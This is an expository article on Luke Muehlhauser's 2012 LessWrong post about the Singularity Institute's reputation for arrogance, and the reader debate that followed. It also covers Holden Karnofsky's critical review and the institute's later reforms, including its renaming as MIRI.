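# Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 post "The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem"

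## The Singularity Institute in January 2012 and what the post said

*The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* is a post of about 300 words that Luke Muehlhauser published on the web forum LessWrong on 18 January 2012. He was then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area that worked on the risks of smarter-than-human artificial intelligence. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Muehlhauser wrote that the institute seemed arrogant and perhaps was, shared a friend's letter about how this looked to mathematicians, and asked readers what to do about it. The post drew 307 comments.

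### The institute and its people

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000. In a Reddit Q&A, Muehlhauser described it as "basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group". Its central worry was that an AI does exactly what its programmers specify, so a very capable one with a slightly wrong goal could cause a disaster. In a September 2011 interview that MIRI (2011) still hosts, Muehlhauser gave the example of an AI told to maximize pleasure. It might kill everyone while turning most of Earth's resources into computers, then fill the solar system with tiny digital minds that repeat the single most pleasurable experience forever. The institute wanted instead to see "Friendly AI", its name for an advanced AI whose goals reliably match what humans want. Staff thought most of the open problems in building one lay in mathematics and philosophy, and they told programmers who offered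 to help, "What we need are mathematicians. Are you brilliant at math?"

In September 2011 the institute was spending $368,000 a year to support eight full-time staff, four of them researchers. It had just raised $250,000 in a summer fundraiser in which nobody gave more than $25,000. It also held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and had run camps that taught rationality.

Yudkowsky had no formal technical training and was better known for his prose than for papers. He had written hundreds of blog posts on reasoning, philosophy and AI, known as the Sequences, and in 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, where readers vote posts and comments up or down. He also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction that Muehlhauser credited with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money from that summer fundraiser. In 2010 the institute itself published his paper on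 "timeless decision theory", a proposed account of rational choice. According to notes from early 2011 hosted by Open Philanthropy (2011), he was writing two books on rationality while his colleagues Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman tried to get the group's ideas into academic venues, partly for the prestige.

Muehlhauser was a newcomer. He had studied psychology at university, found he learned faster alone, and left without a degree. Nikola Danaylov (2012) raised his lack of a degree with him as a criticism in *Luke Muehlhauser*, an interview posted two days before the arrogance post. The institute noticed him after he very quickly collected more than 10,000 points from reader votes on LessWrong. In April 2011 he moved to the Bay Area and worked as an unpaid visiting fellow. The board hired him as a researcher on 1 September, and by early December he was executive director, nine months or less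 after he first got in touch.

One of his first acts in the job was the *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, from December 2011, in which he took up a question about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". He had shared this worry in March 2011, when, still an outsider, he urged the institute to publish in mainstream journals to look more credible. He later changed his mind because journals required dozens of hours of polishing per paper and took between four months and two years, and more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts anyway. He guessed that 30 to 40 papers existed only in people's heads. In the comments under the video, he also conceded that the shortage of published research was a decent candidate for many people's real reason to dismiss the institute.

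Five weeks before the post, Muehlhauser already knew about the publication gap and had explained it mostly as a sensible use of time. The friend's letter gave reason to think the gap did more harm than he had allowed for, because of how the institute talked about itself in the meantime.

### Complaints from 2010

The charge of arrogance predated Muehlhauser's time at the institute. In August 2010 a graduate student in pure mathematics, multifoliaterose (2010), argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* that Yudkowsky's way of talking was damaging his own cause, the reduction of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The student reasoned that a listener who hears an unbelievable claim doubts it and also thinks less of whatever else the speaker stands for. If the speaker is known for worrying about existential risk, the listener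 becomes less willing to think about it than before. According to the student, the effect is worst when the claim looks like a bid for status, and it is the same whether or not the claim is true, because the listener can't check.

The student's main evidence was a remark by Yudkowsky about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and another colleague would have the task of "recognizing another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up". The student also said that most of the smart people they knew from graduate school who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. The student concluded that a donation to the institute probably did net harm, and that donors should withhold money until staff took more care.

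This was based on one person's acquaintances, and Shulman thought the institute's net effect on interest in existential risk was positive. Vassar apparently replied that people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be worth recruiting, though the student acknowledged in the post that this might be a misunderstanding. In 2014 the student added a note to the post, saying that it drew on a "somewhat unrepresentative" picture of the institute and that the concerns, though legitimate, had mattered less than they seemed to at the time.

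On 19 August the same author published the third post in the series, *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, which criticized Yudkowsky personally. The student argued that people flatter themselves by default, so anyone who wants accurate beliefs should take some pride in self-doubt, and that Yudkowsky had told his readers not to. The student suspected that Yudkowsky believed he was close to being the most important person in history, and called such a belief a delusion of grandeur in someone who had not yet visibly changed the world. After a reader pointed to an older post in which Yudkowsky had publicly doubted his own abilities, the student added a correction.

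Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether the post implied that "no one is ever allowed to believe they're saving the world". He objected to forbidding a conclusion because of what it would suggest about the psychology of the person who holds it. He argued that whether his work mattered depended on facts about AI, and that critics should argue about those. The student then put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical role in a successful Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion. Yudkowsky replied that he wished the rules of argument let him declare that his opponent had blown himself up. Another commenter's rough estimate was one in ten thousand or better, and several people noted the irony of a critic of overconfidence giving a number as extreme as the student's.

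Yudkowsky made the stronger case in that exchange, but he did not resolve the first post's complaint, which was about how a claim sounds to people who cannot check it. A good argument that the claim might be true does not help those people.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who advised the institute and had his own general AI project, raised a different objection. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the think tank IEET reprinted, Goertzel (2010) wrote that people influenced by the institute had left hostile comments on a blog post about his project, and that others had then asked him to set out his views. He objected to one line of the institute's thinking, not to its existence or most of its work. As he reconstructed it, an advanced general AI built without a provably Friendly design will probably improve itself very fast, and the result will probably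 be a superhuman system whose goals fit human values too poorly for it to keep humans around. He granted that this "makes sense, if you accept the premises", but he did not accept them.

Goertzel's complaint about credibility was that he had to reconstruct the argument himself. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and still found no clear statement of it. When he asked the institute's people for a formal version, they sent him to LessWrong. Muehlhauser took him seriously. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began a written exchange between them on 13 January, five days before the arrogance post, and Muehlhauser opened it with a list of things on which they agreed.

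### "Leveling Up in Rationality"

"Leveling Up in Rationality", which Muehlhauser had posted on LessWrong the day before, prompted the arrogance post. It starts with the hobbits of *The Lord of the Rings*, who come home to find ruffians in charge and discover that their travels have made them strong enough to deal with it. Muehlhauser had felt the same on a Christmas visit to Minnesota: "And I'm just so much more powerful than I used to be."

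He then numbers his powers from 0 to 3 and gives results for each: curiosity, belief propagation (letting a change of mind in one area carry through to the others), scholarship, and acting on ideas. He read up on blog traffic and within six months had one of the most popular atheism blogs. He skimmed dozens of books on dating and had enough success to stop worrying about it. He studied the science of happiness and went from occasionally suicidal to stably happy. He took the arguments about AI seriously, quit his job, and ended up running the institute. He hedges, admitting for example that he could have gained these powers some other way. But near the end he wonders what a "Level 60 rationalist" would look like, suggests a cross between Yudkowsky and a self-help author, and says a few dozen such people might save the world.

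Some readers disliked the essay. One called it "a self-congratulatory collection of applause lights"; "applause lights" is LessWrong's term for statements that invite approval without saying much. Another counted it as his third "yay rationality" post in a short time and said that the motivational value was fast approaching zero. The most useful comment came from a reader who thought Muehlhauser had broken a rule against making high-status claims in public. This reader argued that everyone on the site already knew from Muehlhauser's work that he was clever and productive, so telling them added nothing and annoyed them. When someone objected that the claims were true, the reader answered that the gut reaction "has nothing to do with truth values", which is close to what the mathematics student had said in 2010.

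The reception was mixed. Louie Helm, the institute's director of development, defended the essay as specific and well sourced, and several other readers liked it. It finished with about 50 net votes, compared with more than 200 for an essay of Muehlhauser's from four days earlier.

### The post and the friend's letter

Muehlhauser opens the arrogance post by explaining that he meant that essay to make a modest claim. Despite doubts about whether extreme rationality does much for people, he saw reason to hope it can if other things go right, such as beating procrastination, and he gave examples from his own life. Some readers instead heard "I'm super-awesome. Don't you wish you were more like me? Yay rationality!" He calls this a failure on his part and says it fits a larger pattern of the institute "seeming too arrogant and (perhaps) being too arrogant".

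The parenthesis matters, but he does not develop it. Better wording would fix the problem if the institute only seemed arrogant, but would merely hide it if the staff really had too high an opinion of their own abilities. Nearly everything in the friend's letter, which takes up about half the post, is about how the institute seemed.

The friend says that praising yourself is taboo among Caltech undergraduates and academic mathematicians. People are supposed to be judged by their results, so a winner of the Fields Medal (the most famous prize in mathematics) and a complete failure both gain status "purely passively", and both must appear not to care how clever they are. People learn this norm as they train. The friend thinks Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky did not feel the taboo because they had no such training.

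Yudkowsky claimed world-class mathematical ability but had few technical publications. A mathematician who meets that combination has no favorable example to compare it with. The self-praise suggests that the speaker did not grow up in the field, and no body of work outweighs that impression, so the mathematician takes the arrogance itself as evidence of "technical cluelessness". This inference was one of the reasons the friend gave the institute no money until after meeting someone from it in person.

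This is a plausible account of how mathematicians react, but the taboo is a weaker test of ability, because it separates insiders from outsiders better than it separates good mathematicians from bad ones. A brilliant self-taught person would break it as readily as a crank would. Published results could distinguish the two, but the institute had few. The friend's change of mind also suggests that the test is weak, since direct contact with one person was enough to outweigh the bad signal, though most mathematicians would never have that contact.

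They were also the people the institute most wanted. In *High impact interview 1*, from about the same time, Muehlhauser told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that his most important hires would be people of the calibre of International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalists. He described his ideal team as "9 young John Conways", after the British mathematician, plus Yudkowsky. He added that most young elite mathematicians did not realize "save the world" was a career option for them, though if the friend was right, that pitch suited them badly.

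The letter ends with two examples from Muehlhauser's own writing. One is the list of powers, which the friend says impressed only people who were already impressed. The other is a boast that the people in the institute's conversations all know and use "an insane amount" of science. The friend writes that any Caltech undergraduate would roll their eyes at this, because the amount is "insane" by the general public's standards but not by working scientists'. The boast almost certainly comes from *Can the Chain Still Hold You?* (2012), a popular essay Muehlhauser posted on 13 January. In the current version of the matching sentence, everyone at the table applies "a broad and deep scientific understanding", so he probably toned it down after the complaint.

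The evidence is thin for a claim about an entire organization. Muehlhauser cites one essay that some readers disliked and one anonymous friend. He doesn't mention the 2010 posts or Goertzel, though they would have made a better case for a "larger pattern" than anything he cites. The only harm he documents is a single delayed donation. Four months later, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell gave a fuller statement of a potential funder's doubts in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

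Muehlhauser proposes no remedy and closes with three questions for readers. What were the most egregious examples of the institute's arrogance? On which subjects and in which ways was it too arrogant, and were there any on which it was not arrogant enough? What should it do about this?

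## How readers and Yudkowsky answered

The highest-rated comment under *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* received 79 net votes. Its writer wanted the institute to succeed but found the claims about its staff's powers "really self-congratulatory and, well, lame", and wondered how people who knew insane amounts of science could fail to get one volunteer in 200 to spread some links. Many other well-liked comments were just as blunt. The commenters were LessWrong regulars, so they were a poor sample of the academics and donors whose opinion the institute needed. Anyone whom Yudkowsky's manner had driven away for good was unlikely to vote, so the thread may well understate the problem.

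### Too little modesty, or too few results?

Readers with scientific training recognized the taboo the friend had described. Shmi, who had gone to graduate school in physics, called a lack of modesty "a major red flag" and typical of cranks, and noted that Stephen Hawking did not say "Hawking radiation". Another commenter, who worked in particle physics, had been in a meeting that day where a supervisor advised an undergraduate to leave academic titles off her slides because a doctorate is nothing special in those circles.

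The same commenter suggested that the norm comes from how ability is distributed in a good physics department. Such a department takes only people from the top end of the ability range, and most of them are near the bottom of that group. Boasting reminds the majority of this, so they discourage it.

The mathematics student who had attacked Yudkowsky in 2010 came from the same culture, and now conceded that academia is unusually strict about modesty and that the earlier criticism had been "off-base" to that extent. The friend's diagnosis still holds, but more narrowly, since the institute could ignore the taboo when writing for the general public but not when recruiting mathematicians.

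One commenter instead blamed missing results, and thought few readers would mind accurate boasts. The commenter said the institute had claimed advances in decision theory for years without publishing them, and had claimed to have solved old philosophical problems without impressing the specialists. Muehlhauser corrected one detail, saying that most of his "30-40 papers" were about strategy, not decision theory. He wrote that he otherwise almost entirely agreed, which was a larger concession than any in his post.

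He had conceded less in his reply to the top comment. There he defended Yudkowsky's record by citing an early book-length work on Friendly AI, the Sequences and the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction ever written, and suggested that two hours of conversation with Carl Shulman would resolve most people's doubts. Another commenter, whose reply received 54 votes, assessed the list as an outsider might. He or she described the first item as an eleven-year-old text that its author now considered defunct and the second as some blog posts that some people like, and asked of the third, "How is this relevant to saving the world, again?" Someone objected that the fan fiction was a wonderful way to start conversations about existential risk. But it works only on people who have read it, while a journal article impresses even people who never read the article.

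Another user, komponisto, offered a formula that accommodates both diagnoses. Most people, komponisto suggested, judge arrogance by a ratio:

perceived arrogance = (status the speaker seems to claim) ÷ (status the listener grants the speaker)

Komponisto thought this unfair and wanted the numerator to be the status the speaker believes he is claiming. That may be ethically right, but an institute looking for money and mathematicians has to deal with the ratio its listeners use. It can lower that ratio by claiming less status or earning more, and nearly every remedy in the thread does one or the other.

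### Which charges held up

The friend's most damaging example was that Yudkowsky had claimed world-class mathematical ability, but nobody could find where he had said so. One commenter had asked around without success, and remembered Yudkowsky wishing he were better at mathematics. A reply, evidently from Muehlhauser, said the institute had considered hiring an advanced tutor for Yudkowsky: "He's pretty damn good at math but he's not Terence Tao." Yudkowsky challenged readers to find anywhere he had called himself a mathematical genius.

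A first-time poster, jeremysalwen, answered with "The Level Above Mine", an older essay by Yudkowsky. In it, Yudkowsky places himself near the level of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, is surprised to learn that he is not the smartest person a colleague knows, and says he must "confess" that he may not be a genius like Jaynes or John Conway. He also thinks he may have missed that level only because he studied too little mathematics as a child. He never makes the claim outright but strongly hints at it, which jeremysalwen called "Schrodinger's Genius". The friend had probably turned this hint into a boast. The defence also left Yudkowsky open to another criticism. If he really was at the level of an advanced undergraduate, as one of his defenders estimated, it was fair to ask, as one critic did, why someone so worried about AI had not studied more.

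A commenter objected to the claim that a gift to the institute does more good than a gift to any other charity, because the claim came from the people who would get the money and depended on several unproven premises. Muehlhauser could not remember where anyone had said this. When a reader pointed him to a Q&A video in which Yudkowsky had, Muehlhauser acknowledged it and said Yudkowsky was "more forceful on this than I am".

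The best evidence of arrogance came from XiXiDu, a persistent critic, who quoted Yudkowsky. In one passage, from the essay "Competent Elites", Yudkowsky describes going to a mainstream AI conference, finding the ordinary researchers there "way below the level of the big names", and leaving early. In another, he says that normal researchers in general AI are not evil, or even dangerous as individuals, but are dangerous as a mob. Muehlhauser agreed that the passages sounded arrogant, then asked, "do you think any of the claims in these paragraphs is false?"

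Readers objected to this. One pointed out that Muehlhauser had requested examples of arrogance and was now judging them by a different test. Another said that truth has nothing to do with tone. A third did address whether the quotations were true, and summarized them as a claim that Yudkowsky understood AI far better than nearly all professionals. This reader found the claim improbable on its face and said it needed some great achievement to support it. XiXiDu thought some of the statements were wrong and all of them were disastrous public relations, because the institute could not solve Friendly AI alone and needed other people's money and top mathematicians. One defender warned that quotations picked from more than 700 posts and articles might mislead. That is a fair point about Yudkowsky's character, but it doesn't help with publicity, because hostile readers will pick the same quotations.

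Some complaints were about conduct. In the worst episode, a LessWrong user called Roko posted a thought experiment about what a future AI might do, and Yudkowsky berated him in public and then deleted the discussion. Yudkowsky's defenders said he was trying to protect anxious readers, at least two of whom had found the idea very upsetting. The commenter who raised the episode saw arrogance in the belief that another person's stupidity entitles you to shout at them, not in the deletion. Another reader recalled an old mailing-list exchange in which Yudkowsky humiliated someone who then spent years disparaging the institute online. The reader thought five minutes of tact would have prevented this.

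### Yudkowsky's explanation

After his challenge about mathematical genius, Yudkowsky suggested that much of the institute's "arrogance" was "simply made up by people who have an instinctive alarm" about goals beyond a person's social status, or about outsiders trespassing on sacred ground. He thought these people then invented data to fit. He said he did not know what the alarm felt like, so he could only guess at what triggered it.

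Someone replied that the first sentence of Yudkowsky's comment had itself struck them as arrogant because of its wording, not its content. Yudkowsky believed this, but he wanted any theory of the reaction to explain equally well why the same people find Harry, the boy hero of his fan fiction, unbearable. He dismissed any theory that covered only the institute. He wanted to know what produces a response that takes less than a second, and he put little trust in the reasons people find for it afterwards.

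Yudkowsky's test is sensible because the two reactions sound so alike, but other theories pass it as easily as his. ArisKatsaris, who had given the institute hundreds of dollars and still thought Harry was a jerk, said Harry treats people with "horribly bad manners". Another reader suspected the cause was bluntness and remembered a Polish calculus professor whose American students thought he was arrogant. Either bad manners or bluntness would explain both reactions without any alarm about status.

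XiXiDu's quotations are harder to explain with Yudkowsky's theory. They are genuine, and in the conference story he ranks other people below himself but does not announce a goal above his station. That can annoy a listener who has no objection to ambition. The theory better explains the reaction of the commenter who said that all the talk of "saving the world" made the staff sound like the new Justice League.

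One commenter agreed that the institute seemed arrogant because it acted above its station, but thought the critics were describing something real, since that is roughly what "arrogant" means. The commenter argued that the institute needed this kind of arrogance to do its job and should keep it, but should stop acting as if it were too important to learn from anyone else.

### "Hero Licensing"

By 2017 Yudkowsky had moved closer to that position. *Inadequate Equilibria*, his short book from that year, is about when people should think they can do something unusually well. In one chapter he attributes excessive modesty to fear of public failure and to what he calls "status regulation". Status is scarce, he argues, so people feel an urge to slap down anyone who acts as if they have more of it than others grant them. The urge has to be hard to cheat, so a good argument rarely switches it off.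 Yudkowsky used to think people objected only to claiming credit for work not yet done, not to announcing an attempt. He had since concluded that most people think you need a certain standing before you may even try.

In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky (2017) dramatized this as a conversation in a park in 2010, when he was starting the fan fiction. A masked visitor from 2014 reveals that it will become the most-reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its site. The younger Yudkowsky says he would have put the chance of that much success at about 10%. He would gladly bet on it at odds of 20 to 1 and would get nervous betting against it at 4 to 1. The geometric mean of those odds is about 9 to 1 against, which is a 10% chance.

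A critic named Pat Modesto puts Yudkowsky's chances at 1 in 1,000. Pat throws out 99% of the stories as bad or uninspired, which leaves 5,000. Pat then generously places Yudkowsky among the best 500 of those and halves his chances to allow for other sites. When Pat asks what Yudkowsky has written that justifies his own estimate, Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license", meaning that he is being asked to prove he already has the status to attempt the project.

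A second critic, Maude, takes the AI problem very seriously and knows nothing about fan fiction. She thinks the AI research is the outrageous ambition, while Pat, who knows the fan fiction world's prizes and politics, thinks the story is harder. Yudkowsky's theory is that both judge each project's difficulty by how prestigious its field feels to them. The comparison would make a good experiment with real people, but Yudkowsky wrote both characters' lines. The fan fiction is also a single success picked after the fact, so it doesn't show how often people this confident turn out to be right, which a donor needs to know.

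One reader cited "Competent Elites" to dispute Yudkowsky's description of himself in the dialogue as blind to status. In that essay, he is astonished that people he had expected to be fools in business suits are visibly smarter, and even more alive, than ordinary people. To this reader, that suggested Yudkowsky perceives status vividly and awards it on unusual grounds. If so, his remarks about the lesser researchers at the conference were status judgments too.

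Another reader defended Pat, arguing that promises about future work are easy to make and can draw attention away from authors who have already finished something good. In this reader's view, rebuking people who make such promises protects those who have earned their credit. A third reader thought the best answer to "what makes you think you're good enough?" was silence, since the result would settle the matter. Someone pointed out that silence does not work when a potential funder is asking, as was the case for the institute.

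A 2017 review of *Inadequate Equilibria* on the blog Bayesian Investor called status regulation "pretty plausible" but hard to detect. It also contrasted Yudkowsky with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises people to combine their own theory of a case with the record of similar cases, whereas Yudkowsky tends to treat the two as opposed. In the book's conclusion, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the book to help underconfident people much more than overconfident ones, and few of the 2012 critics would have called the institute underconfident.

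In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observed that his field, theoretical computer science, is full of well-defined problems that even a total outsider can get credit for solving. An outsider who solves one soon has no need of a "hero license," the status people expect someone to have before attempting ambitious work.

### The remedies

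The same idea was behind one of the shortest proposals of 2012, whose author put new formal mathematics first "by a big margin". Others suggested solving a hard open problem in any technical field, even one unrelated to AI, because unambiguous proof of competence would be worth the time lost. People who dislike an author can still check a proof, and those who cannot check it can rely on others who have. When Raemon, who could not judge the staff's ability directly, asked whether they could take some standard test, another user answered that the GRE, the American graduate admissions exam, does not separate the good from the very good, since about 6% of people who take it get a perfect mathematics score.

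XiXiDu offered as a model Greg Egan, a science fiction writer who had published research on quantum gravity. The mathematical physicist John Baez, one of Egan's co-authors, had told XiXiDu that Egan found the key approximation and made Baez feel like a slacker. XiXiDu wrote that academics ought to be saying such things about Yudkowsky if they were true. A defender answered that the institute's people had already done groundbreaking work in decision theory and were writing it up.

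Shmi asked for at least a couple of properly referenced papers a year, submitted to conferences or journals. One commenter doubted that papers would change anyone's behaviour. A long-time donor replied that the shortage of papers was a main reason they wondered whether to keep donating. Another user, antigonus, said "publish more papers" was shorthand for the harder task of defending controversial ideas well enough that many experts outside the institute's circle would take them seriously.

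More careful speech would take far less effort than mathematics. The commenter who ranked mathematics first ranked careful speech second and named Holden Karnofsky and Carl Shulman as models. XiXiDu, one of the institute's most persistent critics, said they would probably never have criticized it if most of its people had written like those two. That is decent evidence that tone by itself did some of the damage.

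One reader told the institute to get "credible grown-ups" on board. Its main team looked to be in their early thirties and its visiting fellows were mostly students. The reader argued that this suits a web start-up better than a group that says it is working on the most important problem humanity has faced. Respect from an established figure can lend someone credibility. A physicist with a Caltech doctorate who had published on interferometers found Yudkowsky's writing about them incomprehensible and possibly wrong, but still respected him, chiefly because the economist Robin Hanson did.

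Shmi also wanted the institute to separate its rationality training from its work on AI. Muehlhauser replied that this was already going "full steam ahead". He had explained in December that many people saw no connection between the two, and that separate organizations would let them support either one.

Other readers wanted the institute to back up its claims with achievements. One suggested building an AI that could play Go, or ending poverty in Haiti. Another warned that humble claims about saving the world would bring in no money, and recommended the example of Tim Ferriss, a self-help author who boasts constantly but, in this reader's opinion, delivers what he promises. Muehlhauser liked this and said he would try to be a "Rationality Tim Ferriss". A reader called jswan begged him not to, quoting Muehlhauser's description of himself as someone who "now consumes whole fields of knowledge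 in mere weeks" and saying that sentences like that made jswan want to ignore him.

Solvent suggested that Yudkowsky make the bold statements, since everyone already expected him to sound arrogant, while the rest of the staff imitated Shulman. Others could ghost-write Yudkowsky's statements if necessary. The objection was that readers would stop trusting Yudkowsky once they discovered that he had become a figurehead, and Solvent backed away from the ghost-writing. The plan would also work only if outsiders judged staff members individually, but the friend had held Yudkowsky's manner against the whole institute.

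Some readers saw no reason for the institute to change. One outsider said they would not have been more likely to donate if the institute were half as arrogant, because they thought its work had almost no expected value.

### Papers and Yudkowsky's time

Muehlhauser accepted that technical papers by Yudkowsky would "clearly" improve the institute's credibility, but he was "not at all confident" that writing them was the best thing Yudkowsky could do to reduce existential risk. A user named Bugmaster said this sounded as if Yudkowsky was always right and didn't need approval from the academic masses. Muehlhauser was surprised, and said he had meant only that there are many ways to reduce the risk. One user thought Bugmaster's reading was too aggressive, but another had reacted in almost the same way.

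In 2011, Muehlhauser had argued both for and against publishing in mainstream journals. In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, he wrote that journal articles would add credibility, impress donors, save staff from answering the same questions repeatedly and help other researchers join in. A few weeks later, in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, he made his points about time and readership, and added that journals are averse to novelty and that it was easier to influence established academics, as Shulman was doing, since they had already met the requirements of academic publishing.

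In arguing against journals, he treats them mainly as a slow way to spread ideas and gain prestige. Bugmaster said that for most people publication is a test, in which the best scholars in a field look for mistakes the author has missed, and that until this happens nobody can be sure the ideas are right. None of Muehlhauser's four reasons for publishing was that a referee might find an error.

Muehlhauser did offer an alternative in the December video, where he compared the institute's online work on decision theory to the Polymath Project. Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had put a hard problem on his blog, and in 37 days 27 people produced what Gowers believed was a solution. But Gowers already had his reputation, and even he faced months of cleanup afterwards, which was the part Muehlhauser most wanted to avoid.

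Shmi thought writing papers was a good use of Yudkowsky's time but formatting them wasn't, and suggested as a compromise that the institute find a starving graduate student to do the editing for very little money. Another reader said the institute already had someone doing it for free.

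## What the institute changed from 2012 to 2015

One commenter in the January thread had named Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, as a model of careful speech. In May 2012 Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. The post was polite but far more damaging than anything in the thread. Karnofsky thought that withholding money from the institute would probably do more for its mission than donating.

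### Karnofsky's review

Much of the review deals with the institute's argument about AI. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a very powerful AI, believed it had an airtight argument that the AI's goals were Friendly, and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory experimentally first.

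Karnofsky preferred what he called "tool" AI. A tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with routes, while an agent also carries out the action. He found almost nothing from the institute on why advanced AI would have to be an agent. He also thought the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions, and that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would very probably come to look meaningless or unimportant.

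His other complaints were about the organization, which published little for its size, had few impressive endorsements, and spent most of its time on things other than AI theory. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

One of Karnofsky's complaints, which bears directly on arrogance, was that the institute's staff and supporters believed they were more rational than other people. He saw no good evidence that they were. He had enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with little in them, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which don't show that the author can play. He wrote that when outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, the institute seemed to blame their rationality when it should have sharpened or re-examined the arguments.

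The friend had described how self-praise sounds to mathematicians, but Karnofsky thought the belief behind the self-praise was doing harm. He thought it affected whom the institute hired, whose criticism it took seriously and how far it trusted untested theories. If he was right, the institute really was too arrogant, which Muehlhauser had said in January was possible.

Muehlhauser had read a draft, and Karnofsky printed his response at the top. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or mistaken ones that the institute had never answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this response significantly in the institute's favor.

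### The replies

Yudkowsky replied in June, but only about tool AI. Muehlhauser summarized that reply in his own much longer one, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, in July 2012. Both argued that a tool has hidden dangers too, and that making one safe takes the same kind of expert, someone who can look at an AI's mathematics and see what it would do in the real world. Muehlhauser added that people have an incentive to build agents because agents are powerful, so even if the first six teams carefully built only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

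He conceded much more about the organization, saying that its arguments were often vague and that it lacked endorsements, partly because it hadn't tried very hard to get them. He still thought its people were generally more rational than most people, but said they had "often overestimated their own rationality, myself included". He also acknowledged that the institute had some bad reputation that a new organization could avoid, but he thought reforming the institute would be easier.

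Karnofsky proposed impressive achievement as a test of rationality. Muehlhauser resisted this, answering that rationality predicts success only weakly and that inheriting a billion dollars is a more reliable way to succeed. His point is reasonable about individuals, but it removes the most obvious way for an outsider to check the institute's opinion of itself, and he didn't offer another.

### Repairing the management

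In a comment under Karnofsky's review, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011, when he and Louie Helm joined the staff. Before then the institute had no strategic plan, no working donor database and almost no record of what its projects cost. It ignored its accountant's recommendations. It exported papers to PDF straight from a word processor, sometimes without the authors' names. It monitored its bank accounts so loosely that two former employees stole money before anyone noticed.

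By May 2012 the institute had a board-approved plan, monthly progress reports, staff work logs and a standard format for papers. It now had fewer accounts, and several people checked them. By July it had won court judgments against both thieves and recovered several thousand dollars. Muehlhauser said his list of improvements showed an organization "finally reaching a 'basic' level" of competence, and that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate.

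Yudkowsky replied that the improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, writing that many of them had cost almost nothing and came directly from *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. He thought the obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality", which was very close to Karnofsky's complaint. Yudkowsky then clarified that he had known he couldn't run the organization, that the people he hoped would run it hadn't managed to either, and that donations had kept it running long enough to find Muehlhauser.

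According to another commenter, Yudkowsky had read that handbook in 2000, when he was founding the institute. If so, the institute needed someone who would act on ordinary advice more than it needed the advice itself. A reader with experience of other small charities thought the pattern was normal for them. That is a fair defence of the staff, but the institute had claimed to be unusually rational, so being about as badly run as other young charities still counted against it.

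Readers liked the candor, and one wrote, "I just fell in love with SI." Most of these repairs were under way before the arrogance post, so it can't have prompted them.

### A new name and a single job

The institute gave up two of its three main activities in 2012. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) took over the rationality training. One of Muehlhauser's internal arguments for launching CFAR was that the institute's own staff needed to become more rational. In December, Singularity University, a separate organization, bought the Singularity Summit.

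The institute changed its name because of the sale. When MIRI announced the new name on 30 January 2013, it explained that it had agreed to the change so that people would not confuse it with Singularity University. It did not present the change as a way to improve its image.

Image did affect the choice of the new name, though. In the institute's market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and warned that an organization's activities change. The institute chose a deliberately vague name, "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", similar to those of the Santa Fe Institute or a university department. Muehlhauser had also noted in July that many people mistakenly thought the institute's case depended on a sudden leap to superhuman AI, and that the name "Singularity Institute" encouraged them to think so. The institute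 chose intelligence.org for its new website, due by early March, because miri.org was not available.

In April MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and groups at Oxford and Cambridge could now do it with more prestige than MIRI had. Mathematics also gained "traction" with academics more easily than research on AI strategy. Readers of strategy research have to accept several disputed assumptions first, but a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without believing that it matters to the world.

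This was the best answer anyone at the institute gave to the friend's letter. It let mathematicians judge MIRI by its results, so they no longer had to accept its claims about itself before taking part. In one encouraging case, MIRI posted a draft result on its blog, and several professional mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers, commented within hours.

### The remedies against the record

A late comment under *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* asked how much of the thread's advice anyone had implemented.

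| Remedy | Outcome | Already planned in January 2012? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rationality training from AI work | Done in 2012 | Yes |
| Produce new formal mathematics | Done, from November 2012 | In part: the institute was already looking for mathematicians |
| Publish peer-reviewed papers | Partly done | Yes, some were in preparation |
| Speak more carefully | Partly done | No known plan |
| Recruit established senior people | Little progress by the end of 2013 | No known plan |
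| Write grant proposals | On trial by October 2013 | No known plan |
| Prove competence on an unrelated hard problem | Not done | No |

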